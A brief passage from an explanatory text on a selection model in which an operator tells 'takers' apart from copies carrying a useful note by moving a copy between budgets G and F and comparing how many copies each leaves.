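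An operator could tell the two cases apart by moving a copy to another budget. A taker moved from G's budget to F's would leave about 2.8 copies in the next month instead of 1.5, because it would compete with fewer takers. A copy with the useful note would leave three whichever budget it was on.
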